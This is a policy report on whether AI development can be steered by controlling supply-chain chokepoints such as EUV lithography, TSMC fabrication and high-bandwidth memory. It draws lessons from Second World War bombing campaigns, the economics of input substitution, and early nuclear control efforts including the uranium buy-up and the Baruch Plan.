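# Can powerful technologies be steered by controlling their chokepoints? The historical record and the case of AI

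## What a chokepoint is and where AI's supply chain has them

A chokepoint is an input that a technology needs, that few suppliers can provide, and that is slow or expensive to replace. Whoever governs those suppliers can slow the technology, keep someone from getting it, or attach rules to its use. Governments tried this with uranium in the 1940s, and with Western machinery and electronics bound for the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Since 2022 the United States has tried it on China with the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Proposals to govern AI through its hardware usually start from the fact that these chips come from an unusually narrow supply chain.

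### Three tests

To be a chokepoint, an input must be necessary, have few suppliers, and be slow to replace. *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, uses similar criteria to rate a country's exposure: how concentrated the supply is, how easily the input can be substituted, how much switching costs, and how long replacement takes. Many inputs that look like chokepoints don't meet all three conditions.

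A large AI developer can do without Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the market for AI chips. Google owns more AI computing power than any other company, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, attributes that lead to chips Google designs itself.

Electricity is necessary for AI and scarce, but it has too many suppliers to be a chokepoint. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economist's study of concentration along the AI supply chain, reports that a typical new American power plant waits about five years for a grid connection. This wait delays data centres, but it doesn't enable any small group of producers to refuse power to a chosen customer.

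Chipmakers need helium, and Qatar produced roughly a third of the world's supply, but its helium turned out to be quick to replace. Taiwan's chipmakers bought nearly 88% of their rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*. After war with Iran disrupted the Gulf, the United States became the leading source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan by July, according to Wang (2026), in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*. Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium for now* had predicted that chipmakers would cope by drawing on other producers and reserves, recycling, and outbidding other users. About 30% of world supply was still missing in November, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), but the largest chipmaker had shipped more in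 the second quarter than in the first.

A supplier's leverage comes from being able to refuse to supply, and price matters surprisingly little. Akimitsu points to the standard result that when an input's price rises by 1%, the product's cost rises by 1% multiplied by the input's share of that cost. China makes about 99% of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips. If gallium were a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price would raise the chip's cost by about 0.1%. Losing gallium altogether would stop production of those chips, no matter how much their makers were willing to pay.

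### Three uses, two questions

Governments can use a chokepoint in three ways. *Denial* permanently keeps a technology from a particular actor. *Delay* makes an actor, or everyone, reach a capability later. *Conditional access* supplies the input only to those who accept rules on how they use it.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) sets out a version of conditional access for frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time. A state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Within a country, a company that refused oversight could not accumulate enough chips for a very large model. Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made a more modest proposal in a podcast conversation that the United States Studies Centre wrote up. Cloud providers would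 screen their customers and the computations those customers run. Conditional access is the main way a chokepoint can steer a technology as well as slow it, because denial and delay mostly change who has the technology and when.

Advocates of controlling chokepoints also have two different goals, which the debate often conflates. Some want to hold back a rival, while others want to slow everyone, including whoever holds the chokepoint. Both goals involve the same factories, but the politics differ. To hold back a rival, a supplier coalition (the states that must all agree to close the chokepoint) has to give up sales and put up with retaliation, while its members' own AI industries carry on. To slow everyone, the leading states have to restrain their own firms. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States, so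 a general slowdown would fall mainly on the country with the most influence over the supply chain. Evidence that a coalition can hold back a rival is therefore weak evidence that it would slow everyone.

### From the lithography machine to the data centre

Making a chip can take more than a thousand process steps and up to 500 specialised chemicals, according to an OECD count cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Only a few of those steps are relevant to this report.

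**Lithography.** A lithography machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths draw finer features. Features and Targets' *Challenges to Chokepoints* describes the two main types. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and can make chips down to the "7-nanometre" generation (the names no longer describe a real length). Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and make the "5-nanometre" generation and everything after it. Only ASML of the Netherlands builds EUV machines, and it shipped 48 of them in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. *ASML Keeps Lock on EUV Lithography for AI Chip Boom* names Nikon and Canon of Japan and SMEE of China as its competitors in DUV.

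A chip plant also needs machines to deposit, etch and inspect layers. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* lists three American firms (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) and Japan's Tokyo Electron in the top five with ASML. A plant cannot replace one essential type of machine with more of another, so the Netherlands, the United States and Japan each hold something close to a veto.

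**Fabrication.** Three companies make leading-edge logic chips, the ones that do the calculating: TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) reports that both Intel and Samsung sold 2-nanometre products in the first quarter of 2026. For AI, though, TSMC is far ahead. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives it 72.5% of contract chipmaking across all kinds of chips in the second quarter, against 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC. For the logic in AI chips, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, puts TSMC's share at around 90% and suggests that only two or three plants support the process behind most AI chips. (The 92% that many writers quote for Taiwan's share of leading-edge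 logic comes from a 2021 source.) *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts more broadly and puts the number of plants necessary for AI chips at fewer than 20 worldwide, still few enough for inspectors to visit.

**Memory and packaging.** An AI chip spends much of its time fetching numbers, so it needs very fast memory close by. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked memory chips and sits beside the processor. Three firms make it at scale. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix of South Korea 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron of the United States 18%. Samsung had 15% a year earlier, and Kwon's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망* (2026) reports that the bank Bernstein thinks Samsung took the lead in the third quarter. The ranking changes quickly, but the three suppliers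 have stayed the same, which matters more for a chokepoint. The most likely new supplier is China's CXMT, whose share of the ordinary memory market rose from 4% to 10% within a year.

Packaging then joins memory and logic into one working unit. TSMC does about 90% of the advanced kind, by Akimitsu's figures.

**Chip design.** Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip statistics covers six designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD in the United States, and Huawei and Cambricon in China. Akimitsu gives a single firm, evidently Nvidia, about 86% of AI accelerators (another name for AI chips). That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which reports that Google owns around a quarter of the world's AI computing power, much of it on its own designs. The 86% probably leaves out chips that companies build for themselves. The American designers depend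 on the same few factories and memory makers, so a buyer who switches from Nvidia to Google still depends on those suppliers.

**Data centres.** The finished chips go into warehouses full of servers. Epoch AI measures this computing power, or *compute*, in H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. It estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, the last quarter in its ownership data, up from 63% in early 2024. All but Meta run large businesses renting compute to others. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, are among their customers and own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A government that wanted to set conditions on frontier AI could therefore start with a few American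 companies.

Economists compare markets like these with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000, four equal firms score 2,500, and American competition authorities treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| Step | Serious suppliers | Home countries | Latest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | 1 | Netherlands | ASML 100% | 10,000 |
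| Leading-edge fabrication | 3 | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | TSMC about 90% of AI logic | about 5,300 for all contract chipmaking, from TrendForce's shares |
| Advanced packaging | 1 dominant | Taiwan | TSMC about 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3 | South Korea, United States | SK Hynix 50% | about 3,900, from Counterpoint Research's shares |
| AI chip design | 6 | United States, China | Nvidia about 86%, probably excluding in-house chips | no figure |
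| AI data centres | 5 large owners | United States | 71% between them | no figure |
| Use of finished models | about 12 | mainly United States, China | largest provider 19% | about 1,150 |

Supply becomes much more concentrated towards the machines and less concentrated towards the user. The last row is a rough guide because it uses traffic through only one platform, OpenRouter. Many steps in AI's supply chain have one to three manufacturers. By comparison, Belfield reports between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each dual-use item on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the states that coordinate nuclear export rules.

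Counting by firm can mislead, however, because states, not firms, close chokepoints. Developers of frontier models scored only about 490 on the same index in 2025 when counted by firm. Counted by country, they score about 5,500 in Akimitsu's provisional figure for 2026, because nearly all of them are American or Chinese. This high concentration doesn't create a chokepoint, at least for anyone hoping to hold back China, because China is one of the two main suppliers.

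### Training and inference

Training is how a developer builds a model. The developer starts with a network of numbers, called *weights*, runs vast amounts of text and other data through it in batches, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the network's predictions. Thousands of chips share the work and must keep exchanging corrections, so developers pack them into large clusters with very fast connections.

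Training a leading AI model takes an enormous amount of computation. Belfield puts the training of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, at 2×10²¹ operations and that of GPT-4, from 2023, at 2×10²⁵, ten thousand times more. An H100 manages at best about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common training format, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that several governments' rules have used, would take one chip some 8,000 years and thirty thousand chips a little over three months. Acquiring that many scarce chips takes deliberate effort, and hiding them is hard. Developers also need far more computation than a single run uses. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and other research, not final training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million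 H100s by the end of 2025.

Inference means running a finished model. The chips no longer have to adjust the weights, only hold them in memory and calculate with them. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would fill a terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen could hold the model, and two ordinary eight-chip servers would leave some memory free for the calculations. Chip controls that would stop a laboratory from training such a model would therefore barely hinder a group that had obtained a copy and wanted to run it for its own use.

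When a model is served to the public, however, each user needs some computing time. OpenAI, with around a billion users, used roughly half its 2025 compute for inference. So even after a model is trained, a chip shortage limits how many people or automated agents can use it at once. Sim and colleagues find a similar split from the buyer's side, with extremely high exposure in chips and frontier training but only moderate exposure in deployment.

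A model also needs algorithms, data and, once trained, its weights. All three matter as much as chips, but none is a physical chokepoint, because copying them costs almost nothing. Algorithms spread through published papers and researchers who change jobs, and much of the data is public text. By contrast, Akimitsu, citing earlier work on governing compute, notes that authorities can detect chips, count them and deny people access to them.

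A company that keeps its model's weights secret controls access to them about as tightly as any chip supplier controls access to its chips. But that control depends on security, and a single theft can end it. In 2024 Belfield judged that no AI company met even the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a developer can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. Other companies publish their weights, and after that nobody can take them back.

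## Theory: when cutting off an input holds a technology back

When a supplier closes a chokepoint, the target will look for another way to get the same result, and other suppliers can make money by selling to it. Different scholars have studied each of these problems, and they disagree most about how the target responds.

### Power over hubs

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman made the best-known recent case that chokepoints are powerful. In *Weaponised interdependence* (2019), they argue that globalisation has concentrated power in a few places, though many people expected it to spread power out. "Weaponized interdependence" means using a position in a network as leverage over everyone else who depends on that network, a definition close to Drezner's in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2020).

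Farrell and Newman argue that a newcomer to a network tends to connect to whichever member already has the most connections, because a service with more users is worth more, a bigger producer has lower costs, and a central firm learns faster. Over time, a few "hubs" gain far more connections than anyone else. A hub is then hard to replace, because a challenger has to offer something better and also persuade many users to switch at the same time. Farrell and Newman think these inequalities last, at least in the short to medium term, whereas earlier theorists, notably Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, thought they would shrink as others filled the gaps.

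A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Conditional access requires both powers, because a supplier can't enforce rules about how customers use an input if it can't see how they use it.

A state with hubs on its territory can use these powers only if it also has laws and agencies that let it give orders to the firms that run them. Where the hubs lie in several countries, those countries have to act together. Farrell and Newman illustrate this with SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between some 11,000 financial institutions. The United States and its allies could use SWIFT to monitor payments and to cut countries off, so long as they agreed. The European Union hosts SWIFT but has managed to use it this way only when its members were unanimous and the United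 States was pressing them. On the internet, the American government collected huge amounts of intelligence from American firms and cables. But it had no comparable legal power to make those firms cut other countries off, and several administrations thought an open internet served American interests better.

Farrell and Newman also name some limits. Oil has too many sellers for anyone to control it from one point, and a country that trades little has less to lose. Using a hub as a weapon also gives others a reason to leave it. After the United States barred the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE from buying American parts in 2018, China's government began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Farrell and Newman worry more about allies than rivals, because America's allies in Western Europe already control important hubs or could build credible alternatives.

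The theory fits payments better than it fits chips. To replace SWIFT, a country must convince thousands of foreign banks to join another system. Replacing ASML's lithography machines is a very hard engineering problem, but it doesn't require anyone else to switch. Accumulated know-how and scale protect ASML, and a determined rival can work on both at home.

### Essential uses, not essential goods

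The American economist Mancur Olson had reached a more sceptical view in the early 1960s. He asked why blockades and bombing so often disappointed the people who ordered them. His two main cases, recounted in a column on the economics site VoxEU, were the bombing of German industry, in a 1962 article, and Britain's food supply in three wars, in his 1963 book *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage*.

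Olson argued that no good is essential in itself, because every good has many uses, some vital and some trivial, and people who lose part of their supply give up the trivial uses first. Before the Second World War, Britain imported nearly two-thirds of its calories. By 1942, German submarines and the other pressures of war had cut the rate of food imports to half of what it had been in the war's first nine months. Yet calories eaten per person hardly changed. Farmers grew more, and the government rationed luxuries but never bread or potatoes. On this view, a blockade does harm, sometimes serious harm, but the target can usually choose what to give up.

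He thought economic warfare could be useful, but that it fails mainly when the target is rich, so that most goods have many trivial uses, and when the interruption is only partial, so that enough remains for vital uses.

The American bombing of Germany is a good test because planners picked their targets on the opposite assumption. *War of attrition* (Harrison and Voth, 2025) traces their approach to the economist Wassily Leontief, whose tables recorded how much of each industry's output every other industry used. If industries need their inputs in fixed proportions, destroying one input stops production of everything made with it. Ball bearings and synthetic fuel were the two standard examples of such inputs.

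Plants around Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's ball bearings. American bombers hit them on 17 August 1943, and September output there was 35% of its earlier level, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1987), a reprint of the official inquiry's 1945 findings. If output elsewhere was unchanged, national output had fallen by about a third. A second raid on 14 October again did severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of the 228 bombers and did not return for four months.

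Germany used the pause to appoint an official with unlimited priority for labour and materials, spread production across more sites, draw on its stocks and redesign equipment to take other types of bearing. The machine tools had also survived much better than the buildings around them. By the autumn of 1944 output was back to its old level. The Survey found no evidence that the attacks had any measurable effect on essential war production.

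**Synthetic fuel.** Germany had little oil, so it made fuel from coal, mostly in 13 large plants that were its only source of aviation petrol. The Survey puts their output at 316,000 tons a month before the attacks of May 1944, 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September. Aviation petrol fell by an even larger share, from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. Germany again appointed an official with overriding powers, who put as many as 350,000 people to work on repairs, dispersal and underground construction. But the plants were too large and complex to disperse easily, and the bombers kept returning. Leuna, the biggest, was partly running again about ten days after the first raid. Over the following year the Allies attacked it 22 times, and its output averaged 9% of capacity.

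The loss affected the armed forces within months. Germany cut pilot training, and in early 1945 about 1,200 tanks massed against the Soviet army could not move for lack of petrol. The same plants supplied most of the country's synthetic nitrogen, so explosives also ran short, and munitions makers began to pad shells with rock salt.

Olson himself gave fuel as a case where substitution had reached its limit. Germany was already substituting synthetic fuel for imported oil, and because supply had been tight throughout the war, it had few trivial uses left to give up. The Allies also cut the fuel supply much more deeply than the supply of bearings, and they repeated the attacks faster than Germany could repair the damage.

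Historians dispute how much the fuel campaign achieved by itself. Harrison (2020), in *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy*, stresses that Germany held large stocks and rebuilt plants faster than the Allies expected. A separate British inquiry concluded that bombing the railways did more to end fuel supplies, because it stopped deliveries of both coal and finished fuel. It compared 31 railway districts and found that traffic collapsed only in the 23 that the Allies had bombed. War production then fell a month or two after rail traffic did. The evidence linking the fall in production to the fall in traffic is ten monthly observations from a period when everything was collapsing at once, and the inquiry's lead author had planned wartime attacks on railways. The explanation is still plausible, because factories get round a shortage by bringing in substitutes, which in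 1944 had to come by rail or canal.

The British inquiry also found direct evidence for Olson's point about uses. Between April 1943 and June 1944, total output in 21 heavily bombed towns fell 13.7% short of output in 14 towns that had mostly escaped, but war output fell short by only 6%. Germany had pushed much of the loss onto civilians. Harrison and Voth think this worked until about the middle of 1944, when civilians had little left to give and the government was afraid to ask for that.

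The Allies could bomb a plant again after Germany rebuilt it, but a government that withholds exports cannot destroy a rival's new factory. At most, it can also withhold the tools for building one. A control on finished chips therefore stays effective much longer when it comes with a control on the machines that make them.

### Putting a number on substitution

Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is roughly the percentage by which users reduce their ratio of input X to input Z when the price of X rises by 1% relative to that of Z. If the relative price of X doubles, users reduce the ratio by 7% when the elasticity is 0.1 and by 75% when it is 2.

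A standard formula turns this into output:

Y = [aX^r + (1 − a)Z^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, X is the restricted input, and Z is all other inputs. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of X in production. The number r determines how easily X and Z can replace each other, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1/(1 − r).

Suppose a = 0.5 and X and Z both start at 1, so that Y is also 1. Then X falls by 80%, to 0.2, while Z stays the same. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1, and the formula gives [0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1]^(−1) = 1/3, so output falls to 33% of its old level. The table shows the results for other elasticities, along with what happens if X disappears completely and how much Z it would take to undo the 80% cut.

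| Elasticity | Output after an 80% cut in X | Output if X falls to zero | Z needed to restore full output after the 80% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22% | 0% | no amount is enough |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0% | no amount is enough |
| 1 | 45% | 0% | 5 times as much |
| 2 | 52% | 25% | 2.4 times as much |

If the elasticity is below 1, the target can't fully make up for a shortage of X by buying more Z. At 0.5, for example, even unlimited Z would bring output up to only 40%. If the elasticity is above 1, the target can recover fully if it is willing to pay for enough Z, and it can produce something even with no X at all. Olson's claim that no input is essential therefore holds strictly only when the elasticity is above 1. At lower values, his argument depends on the target keeping some supply of X.

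The weight a matters too. With a = 0.05, the same 80% cut leaves output at 83% if the elasticity is 0.5, but at only 28% if it is 0.1. Cutting a minor input can therefore reduce output sharply, but only if almost nothing can substitute for it.

The formula can understate the harm to the target because it holds the elasticity constant however deep the cut goes. In practice, people make the easy substitutions first and each further one is harder, so a 95% cut may hurt far more than the formula implies from experience with a 30% cut. This is one reason Germany's success with bearings was a poor guide to what would happen with fuel.

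### Why time helps the target

The elasticity is not a fixed property of an input. It generally rises with the time that the target has to adjust.

In the first weeks, factories must use their existing machines and designs, which need inputs in nearly fixed proportions. Stockpiles can cover a shortage for a while but don't change those proportions. Over months, engineers redesign products and managers move the remaining supply to its most valuable uses. Over years, firms replace their equipment with models that need less of the scarce input, new suppliers enter, and researchers may find a different method. In the worked example, a rise in elasticity from 0.1 to 0.5 and then to 2 would lift output from 22% to 33% and then to 52%, even if the supplier never relaxed the cut. New domestic production would raise output further by increasing X.

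The cut-off also speeds up this process by making substitutes more profitable. The Stimson Center's *The "Chokepoint" Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024) makes this argument about China. Chinese chip firms had achieved little despite years of large subsidies, partly because Chinese customers could buy better foreign products. Export controls removed that option, so those customers had to work with domestic suppliers. This is a good argument that restriction increases the effort put into replacement, but it doesn't establish how long replacement takes, which could still be decades for a very difficult input.

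A target can start preparing well before the cut-off. Germany built its synthetic fuel industry before the war because it expected a blockade. The United States prepared much less for losing its natural rubber, nearly all of which Japan had cut off by April 1942. Field (2025) argues in *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* that larger stocks, subsidies for growing rubber-bearing plants at home or an earlier synthetic industry could have eased the shortage, and that the country had pursued each only in a limited way before Pearl Harbor. A government that announces or threatens controls long before imposing them gives the target some time to prepare.

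Tightening a chokepoint isn't always safer, because some targets respond with force. Harrison notes that fear of blockade was among the reasons Germany and Japan set out to conquer farmland and raw materials. According to the VoxEU column, American oil sanctions precipitated Japan's attack in 1941.

Delay is therefore a more realistic aim than denial. Its usefulness depends on what the controlling side does with the time. Harrison concludes that in both world wars economic pressure worked alongside fighting and never replaced it. In peacetime, the controlling side might instead use a few years' lead to negotiate an agreement or make the technology safer.

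### Why suppliers break ranks

This section has so far treated the suppliers as a single actor, but they are usually several states. Each would be better off if it kept selling the input while the others withheld it.

A simple inequality shows the problem. A supplier state has reason to keep to an embargo if

pS + F > π

Here S is the harm the state would suffer if the target got the input, and p is how much the state's own sale raises the chance of that. F is the penalty its partners would impose for selling, and π is the profit it would give up by refusing. Suppose S is $10 billion, π is $2 billion and there is no penalty. If this state is the only possible source, p is 1 and it should refuse. If the target has a 90% chance of buying elsewhere anyway, p is 0.1, so the expected harm from the sale is $1 billion, less than the profit, and the state should sell. Each state that sells therefore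 gives the others more reason to sell. A successful embargo also increases the incentive to sell, because it raises the price the target will pay.

How many suppliers must refuse to sell depends on whether they offer rival versions of one product or different products that the buyer needs together. If the products are rivals, every supplier must refuse. For example, the United States and South Korea must both refuse to sell high-bandwidth memory. If the products are complementary, one refusal can be enough. This is why the Netherlands, the United States and Japan each have a near-veto over new chip plants, and why chipmaking equipment is unusually easy for a coalition to control.

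The stakes are rarely equal, however. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study that draws on the Cold War embargo to assess the current controls on China, points out that the United States has more at stake than its partners in the military contest and less in trade. The study also describes how controls undermine themselves. The leading state keeps adding goods to the list, partly because politicians compete to look tough. A longer list is harder to enforce and costs partners more, so they cheat more. The leader then threatens its partners' firms (raising F, in the terms used above), which damages the alliances that the controls rely on.

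### When rivals cooperate

Nuclear weapons are the main case in which supplier states kept a dangerous technology from spreading widely, and they did so during an intense rivalry. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use a game-theoretic model to explain this in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). One of the two popular explanations was that the non-proliferation treaty was a grand bargain, in which most countries gave up the bomb in return for benefits such as civilian nuclear technology. The other was that it was a cartel, in which the superpowers forced everyone else to go without the bomb.

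In Coe and Vaynman's model, stopping the spread of nuclear weapons requires both coercion and voluntary compliance. Some states want the bomb enough that only coercion will stop them, and coercion works only if the superpowers collude, since otherwise a state under pressure from one could turn to the other for help. But coercion takes so many resources that the superpowers can use it only if most countries comply willingly. Coe and Vaynman trace the superpowers' motive to their early experience, when the spread of the bomb disrupted politics inside their alliances.

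Eliza Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) examines the suppliers of nuclear technology. Unless a cartel restrains them, having more suppliers increases competition for customers, and a buyer can play one off against another to get more sensitive technology with weaker safeguards. The great powers try to stop this, and their success depends on how power is distributed among them and how intense their security rivalry is. Gheorghe expected proliferation to become harder to stop as the world shifted from one dominant power to several. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* likewise warns that great-power competition is eroding the cooperation on which non-proliferation was built.

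These theories help explain how leading powers might keep a technology from other countries, but they are not a model for slowing AI everywhere. The superpowers colluded to keep others from getting the bomb while they went on building their own. By analogy, the United States and China might one day agree to keep the most capable AI away from third countries. An agreement to restrain themselves would need a different motive and a way for each to check on the other.

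Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) examines why states manage to agree on limits for some military technologies and not others, focusing on the problem of checking compliance. Nearly all technologies have both civilian and military uses, so dual use alone can't explain the difference. Vaynman and Volpe point to two properties. The first is how easily an inspector can tell a military use from a civilian one. Where this is hard, an agreement needs intrusive inspection. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the civilian economy and the armed forces. Where it is used throughout both, intrusive inspection exposes much that is unrelated to the agreement, including secrets a rival could exploit.

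States can still reach an agreement if a technology's military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart, because inspectors can stay at a distance. They can also reach one if the technology sits in a few isolated facilities, because inspectors can look closely without seeing much else. When uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widespread, states can't verify an agreement without inspections they would find unacceptable. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone".

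Advanced AI chips seem to fall into it, at least if the agreement restricts how they are used. The same chip can run a customer-service assistant or plan a military operation, and data centres hold commercial and government secrets side by side. A limit on the number of chips, or on the size of a training run, would be easier to verify because inspectors wouldn't need to know what the computation was for. But they would still have to get close enough to count, which could expose those secrets.

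### Conditions the evidence can test

*Differential Technology Development*, by the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, surveys past attempts to ban technologies, from margarine to blinding lasers. Bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, and when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail when the technology is cheap, easy to spread and in strong demand. None of the bans he studied was completely effective. By these standards frontier AI is a mixed case, because its infrastructure is huge and visible but demand is enormous and a finished model is easy to copy.

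Taken together, the theories imply that controlling a chokepoint should work best under the following conditions:

- **The cut is deep and the target has little slack.** If Olson is right, a partial cut should show up mostly in low-value uses. The thing to measure is the target's best military or frontier work, since its total output may fall while that work carries on.
- **Replacement is slow compared with the time the controlling side needs.** A five-year delay is a success if five years is enough for the purpose, and a failure if the purpose was permanent denial.
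- **The controls also cover the means of replacement.** Controls that reach the tools, parts and know-how behind an input should outlast controls on the input alone.
- **Suppliers value restraint more than sales, and have the legal power to act on it.** Defection should be more common where the goods are interchangeable, the list is long and partners see little threat.
- **No rival great power steps in as an alternative supplier.** Where one does, the coalition can at best raise the target's costs.
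- **Suppliers can check compliance without learning too much.** Conditional access and mutual limits depend on this much more than a simple refusal to sell does.

A plan to slow everyone also requires that the state holding the chokepoint be able to use it on its own firms, a condition that Farrell and Newman's point about domestic institutions helps to explain. Those firms lobby, employ voters, and can argue that any pause helps a foreign competitor. A foreign target lacks these advantages, so a government may be able to cut off a rival but not to restrain its own industry.

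## Nuclear weapons: from buying up uranium to the export rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group

Governments have tried to control nuclear weapons through their inputs since 1944, a year before the first bomb exploded. Two allies first tried to buy up uranium ore. Diplomats then proposed international ownership of the nuclear industry. Later, suppliers sold reactors to buyers who accepted inspection, and eventually agreed among themselves on what not to export.

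A state cannot build a nuclear weapon without fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) ranks producing this material as the most difficult step towards a weapon. The two practical kinds are enriched uranium and plutonium. Mined uranium is more than 99% uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, and about 0.7% uranium-235, which can. The two are chemically almost identical, so a plant has to separate them by a tiny difference in weight, a process called enrichment. Plutonium barely exists in nature. A reactor makes it from uranium, and a chemical plant then extracts it from the used fuel, which is called reprocessing.

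### Buying up the ore

The United States and Britain formed the Combined Development Trust in 1944 to buy uranium and thorium, a metal that reactors can turn into fissile material, and to keep both from the Soviet Union and other countries. Its chairman was General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, America's wartime bomb programme. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves compiled information on more than fifty countries. The project moved tens of millions of dollars through his personal bank account to keep Congress from asking questions.

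In December 1945 Groves reported the results in a letter that the State Department later published as *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)*. The Trust's group of nations controlled 97% of the uranium coming from countries that were already producing it, and about 65% of the world's thorium. Its share of future uranium supplies was smaller. The British Empire held 60% of the large, lower-grade deposits that could soon be mined commercially, all of it in South Africa, and Sweden held the rest. The group held only 35% of the large low-grade deposits that might be developed in ten years or more if cost were no object, and the rest was in the Soviet Union and Argentina. Groves wrote that complete control was impossible.

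Groves still expected Soviet ore to be of little use, because it was so poor that mining it would make sense only if costs were "completely disregarded". According to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of early attempts to govern the atom, he thought the Soviet Union would need a revolution in extraction techniques and was incapable of one. He is widely quoted as expecting a Soviet bomb to take up to twenty years. The consensus among American intelligence officers, scientists and political leaders was that it would come sooner, and the historian Vince Houghton gives 1953 as their earliest probable date.

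The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Its troops had found roughly 100 tons of uranium oxide in defeated Germany, about what Groves considered the minimum working stock for an atomic project. More came from mines in Saxony and Czechoslovakia, neither of which Groves's letter mentions, and from low-grade ore in Soviet Central Asia. Stalin's government did disregard the cost. It spent more in absolute terms than the United States had, by one historian's estimate that Zaidi and Dafoe cite.

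Spies inside the Manhattan Project also helped the Soviets, as did an official American account of the bomb that the Soviet secret police translated and printed in 30,000 copies, so access to ore doesn't fully explain the early test. But a uranium monopoly was supposed to stop even a country that knew how to build a bomb, and it didn't. Scarce ore may have delayed the Soviet project by some months. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, had made a much better forecast in September 1944, warning that other countries could catch up within four years and that nobody could monopolise the raw materials.

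The attempt also harmed the side that made it. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023) describes how the belief that America could corner the uranium market encouraged Congress to choose secrecy in 1946, even towards Britain and Canada, which had worked on the bomb. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. Confidence in the monopoly also made American officials less worried about an arms race while they were deciding whether to negotiate.

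### International ownership and the Baruch Plan

The proposals of 1946 were much more ambitious, because they would have restrained every country, including the United States, which already had the bomb. Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who had run a large federal power agency, chaired the committee that produced the first detailed plan. Its consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote the plan. They thought inspecting national nuclear industries wouldn't be enough, so they proposed that a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, own the mines, the refineries and every plant that could make bomb material. The authority would also spread its plants across many countries, so that no state would be left far ahead if the arrangement collapsed.

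President Truman then appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American position at the United Nations. Baruch made the plan friendlier to business and harder on the Soviet Union. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered with a counterproposal a few days later.

| Plan (1946) | Mines and refineries | Early steps | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson-Lilienthal, March | International ownership | The Authority is set up, then the United States hands over its bombs and plants in stages | Direct management, with plants balanced between countries |
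| Baruch, June | Private firms, under licence or inspection | A survey of Soviet resources | Swift punishment, with no veto |
| Gromyko, June | National | A ban on atomic weapons, with all of them destroyed within three months | National law, with the Security Council veto kept |

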